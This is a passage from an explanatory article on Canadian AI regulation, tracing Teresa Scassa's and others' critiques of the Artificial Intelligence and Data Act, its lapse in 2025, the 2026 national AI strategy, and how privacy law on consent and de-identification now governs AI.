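Scassa concluded that the government should scrap AIDA and begin a proper consultation. She still wanted AI to be regulated, and recommended agreeing on common standards with the provinces and giving more money and power to existing regulators, including those for privacy, competition, human rights, transport, health and finance. She also suggested that a new or existing independent agency could run a scheme like AIDA's.

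Scassa criticized the lack of public discussion before the government introduced AIDA. The companion document explaining the government's approach came nine months after the bill, and she later told MPs that earlier consultation would have helped people understand both AI and the bill. Defending the government's consultation at the October 2023 hearing, the Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull said that AIDA had gone through more than 300 consultations, but he did not say when they took place.

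The government also tried to supply the missing definition in November 2023, when the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments listing classes of high-impact systems. These included AI used in employment, in health care and emergency services, and with biometric data such as face scans. The list also covered search engines and social media. Michael Geist, another University of Ottawa law professor, had told the October hearing that he found it puzzling to treat search engines and social media like AI used by the police. He also complained that witnesses had to comment on the changes before seeing the text.

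The list answered Scassa's most basic question, which was what systems the law would cover, but she thought it left the structure of the bill unchanged. On 9 March 2026, she told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2026) that the list mostly covered uses of AI that affect people directly, although industrial and manufacturing systems can also be dangerous. The bill was still limited to interprovincial and international trade, and it still exempted the public service and defence.

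The 2023 bar association panel disagreed about what to do next. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, agreed with Scassa that Canada should start again, but for partly different reasons. He wanted Canada to stay close to the United States, its main trading partner, and to let each ministry handle AI in its own field. The justice minister, for example, would deal with AI in the courts. He told the parliamentary committee the same month that the bill was "fundamentally flawed" (Sookman, 2023, *AIDA my appearance before the INDU Committee*). The call to start again therefore came from a lawyer worried about trade and duplication as well as from an academic who wanted stricter rules.

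Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute disagreed with them both. She accepted that the bill had flaws and that Parliament should clarify "high-impact" before passing it, but did not think the flaws were a reason to stop. According to National Magazine, the government expected to need at least two years after the bill passed to write the regulations. Sookman replied that Canada could use those two years to consult on a better bill and pass it.

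That has not happened, and the best argument for Casovan's side is that Canada gave up an imperfect law without getting a better one. But even if Parliament had passed AIDA in early 2024, most of its duties would probably not have taken effect before 2026, and the minister would still have been in charge of them.

A different objection is that Canada needs lighter rules because its businesses already use too little AI. *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, cites a 2023 Statistics Canada report in which only 3.1% of Canadian businesses had adopted AI, and connects this to the country's weak productivity. But the businesses in that report blamed low expected returns and a shortage of skilled staff. These figures don't show that regulation held businesses back, though heavy rules could still make matters worse.

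At a hearing in March 2026, an MP asked Scassa about the claim that regulation scares off investment. She replied that clear rules can help innovators know what to do, and that "there are some innovations we really need to get in the way of". Julien Billot, head of Scale AI, which funds business AI projects, partly agreed with her. He said industry needs rules so that people can trust its systems, although he thought most industrial AI raised far fewer problems than large language models.

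### After AIDA

Bill C-27 died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session and with it every bill still before the House of Commons, as McInnes Cooper's *The Demise Of The Artificial Intelligence And Data Act (AIDA)* (2025) explains. There is no good evidence that Scassa's criticism caused this. Brandusescu and Sieber, in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, blame a series of missed opportunities that delayed the bill until it was too late. Scassa told MPs that the lack of early consultation had created misconceptions that made the bill hard to pass.

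By March 2026 she thought it was clear that AIDA would not return. She disputed the idea that this left Canada with no AI regulation. According to a KPMG survey she cited, 92% of Canadians believed there was none. Privacy law already applied to AI, and regulators and professional bodies had published guidance. The federal government had a directive on automated decisions and was testing a public register of its AI systems. It was also changing the law to allow regulatory sandboxes across the federal sector, one of the tools she had found missing from AIDA.

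Scassa told the committee that this system had three main weaknesses. Many of the measures were voluntary, with little oversight. They were also hard to find, which undermined public trust and especially burdened small businesses. And the government had no overall plan for changing the law. She proposed a national body to coordinate the rules, work with the provinces and hear people's concerns about AI. This is more modest than a new AI act, but it keeps her earlier demand that someone outside industry be responsible.

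The government was then working on a national AI strategy. An MP reminded Scassa of her criticism that its consultation was too short and that people, or even bots, could fill in the online survey repeatedly. He asked whether the government should start again. This time she said no, because she thought the strategy was urgent enough to go ahead as long as public discussion continued afterwards.

The government announced the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026, with no plan for an act to replace AIDA. Young (2026), in *Major changes coming to federal privacy oversight*, sees Bill C-36 on privacy and Bill C-34 on online harms as supplying some of the details. According to the law firm Miller Thomson, Bill C-36 has rules on automated decision systems but, unlike Bill C-27, no general framework for AI.

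The government also plans a new regulator for online safety and privacy, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*. This could meet part of Scassa's demand for an actual regulator. But it is unclear whether it would cover a faulty AI system in a factory, one of the gaps she had pointed out in AIDA.

### Privacy law as AI law

With no general AI act in prospect, much now depends on privacy law, which helps determine what data companies can use to build AI systems. According to PolCommTech's summary of a podcast interview on 2 December 2026, Scassa and the host discussed why privacy rules based on consent and de-identification are struggling to keep up with AI systems that need huge amounts of data.

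In her October 2023 testimony, most of which was about the privacy part of Bill C-27, Scassa had shown how such rules can fail. The bill let a company use personal information without consent if it had a "legitimate interest", but only under certain conditions. For example, the interest had to outweigh any harm to the person. The bill also kept the older idea of implied consent, in which a company infers agreement from the circumstances. Scassa warned that a company could claim implied consent to get around those conditions. She proposed removing implied consent from the bill.

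De-identification removes details such as names so that a record no longer points directly to someone. It is weaker than anonymization because someone may still be able to identify the person by combining the record with other data. Bill C-27 would have let companies share de-identified data with governments, hospitals and other bodies for "socially beneficial purposes" without telling the people concerned. Scassa noted that the government had copied this rule from its earlier bill, where "de-identified" had a stricter meaning. The new bill therefore weakened the protection without changing the rule's wording. She wanted companies at least to notify the Privacy Commissioner.

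She also wanted the law itself to limit the collection of personal data from public websites. Her example was Clearview AI, an American company that copied people's photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition database. Building such a database can turn an ordinary picture of someone receiving an award into sensitive biometric data.

The podcast covered two subjects that had been less prominent in her work on AIDA: minority communities and data sovereignty. Developers may leave minority communities out of the data, as in her work on medical AI, but these communities can also suffer when they have no say in how others use the data. Collecting more data about a community is therefore not enough if its members have no control over the results. Data sovereignty broadly means a country's or community's ability to control its own data, and the podcast discussed why it matters for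 Canada.

Scassa's complaint in the interview that policymakers lack urgency is consistent with her 2023 view that the government should slow down. AIDA was a new law that the public had not had a chance to discuss, whereas the federal Privacy Commissioner's office had published its case for reforming PIPEDA in 2013. Bill C-36 is the third major attempt. Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, thinks that even if the bill passes, it is unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030.
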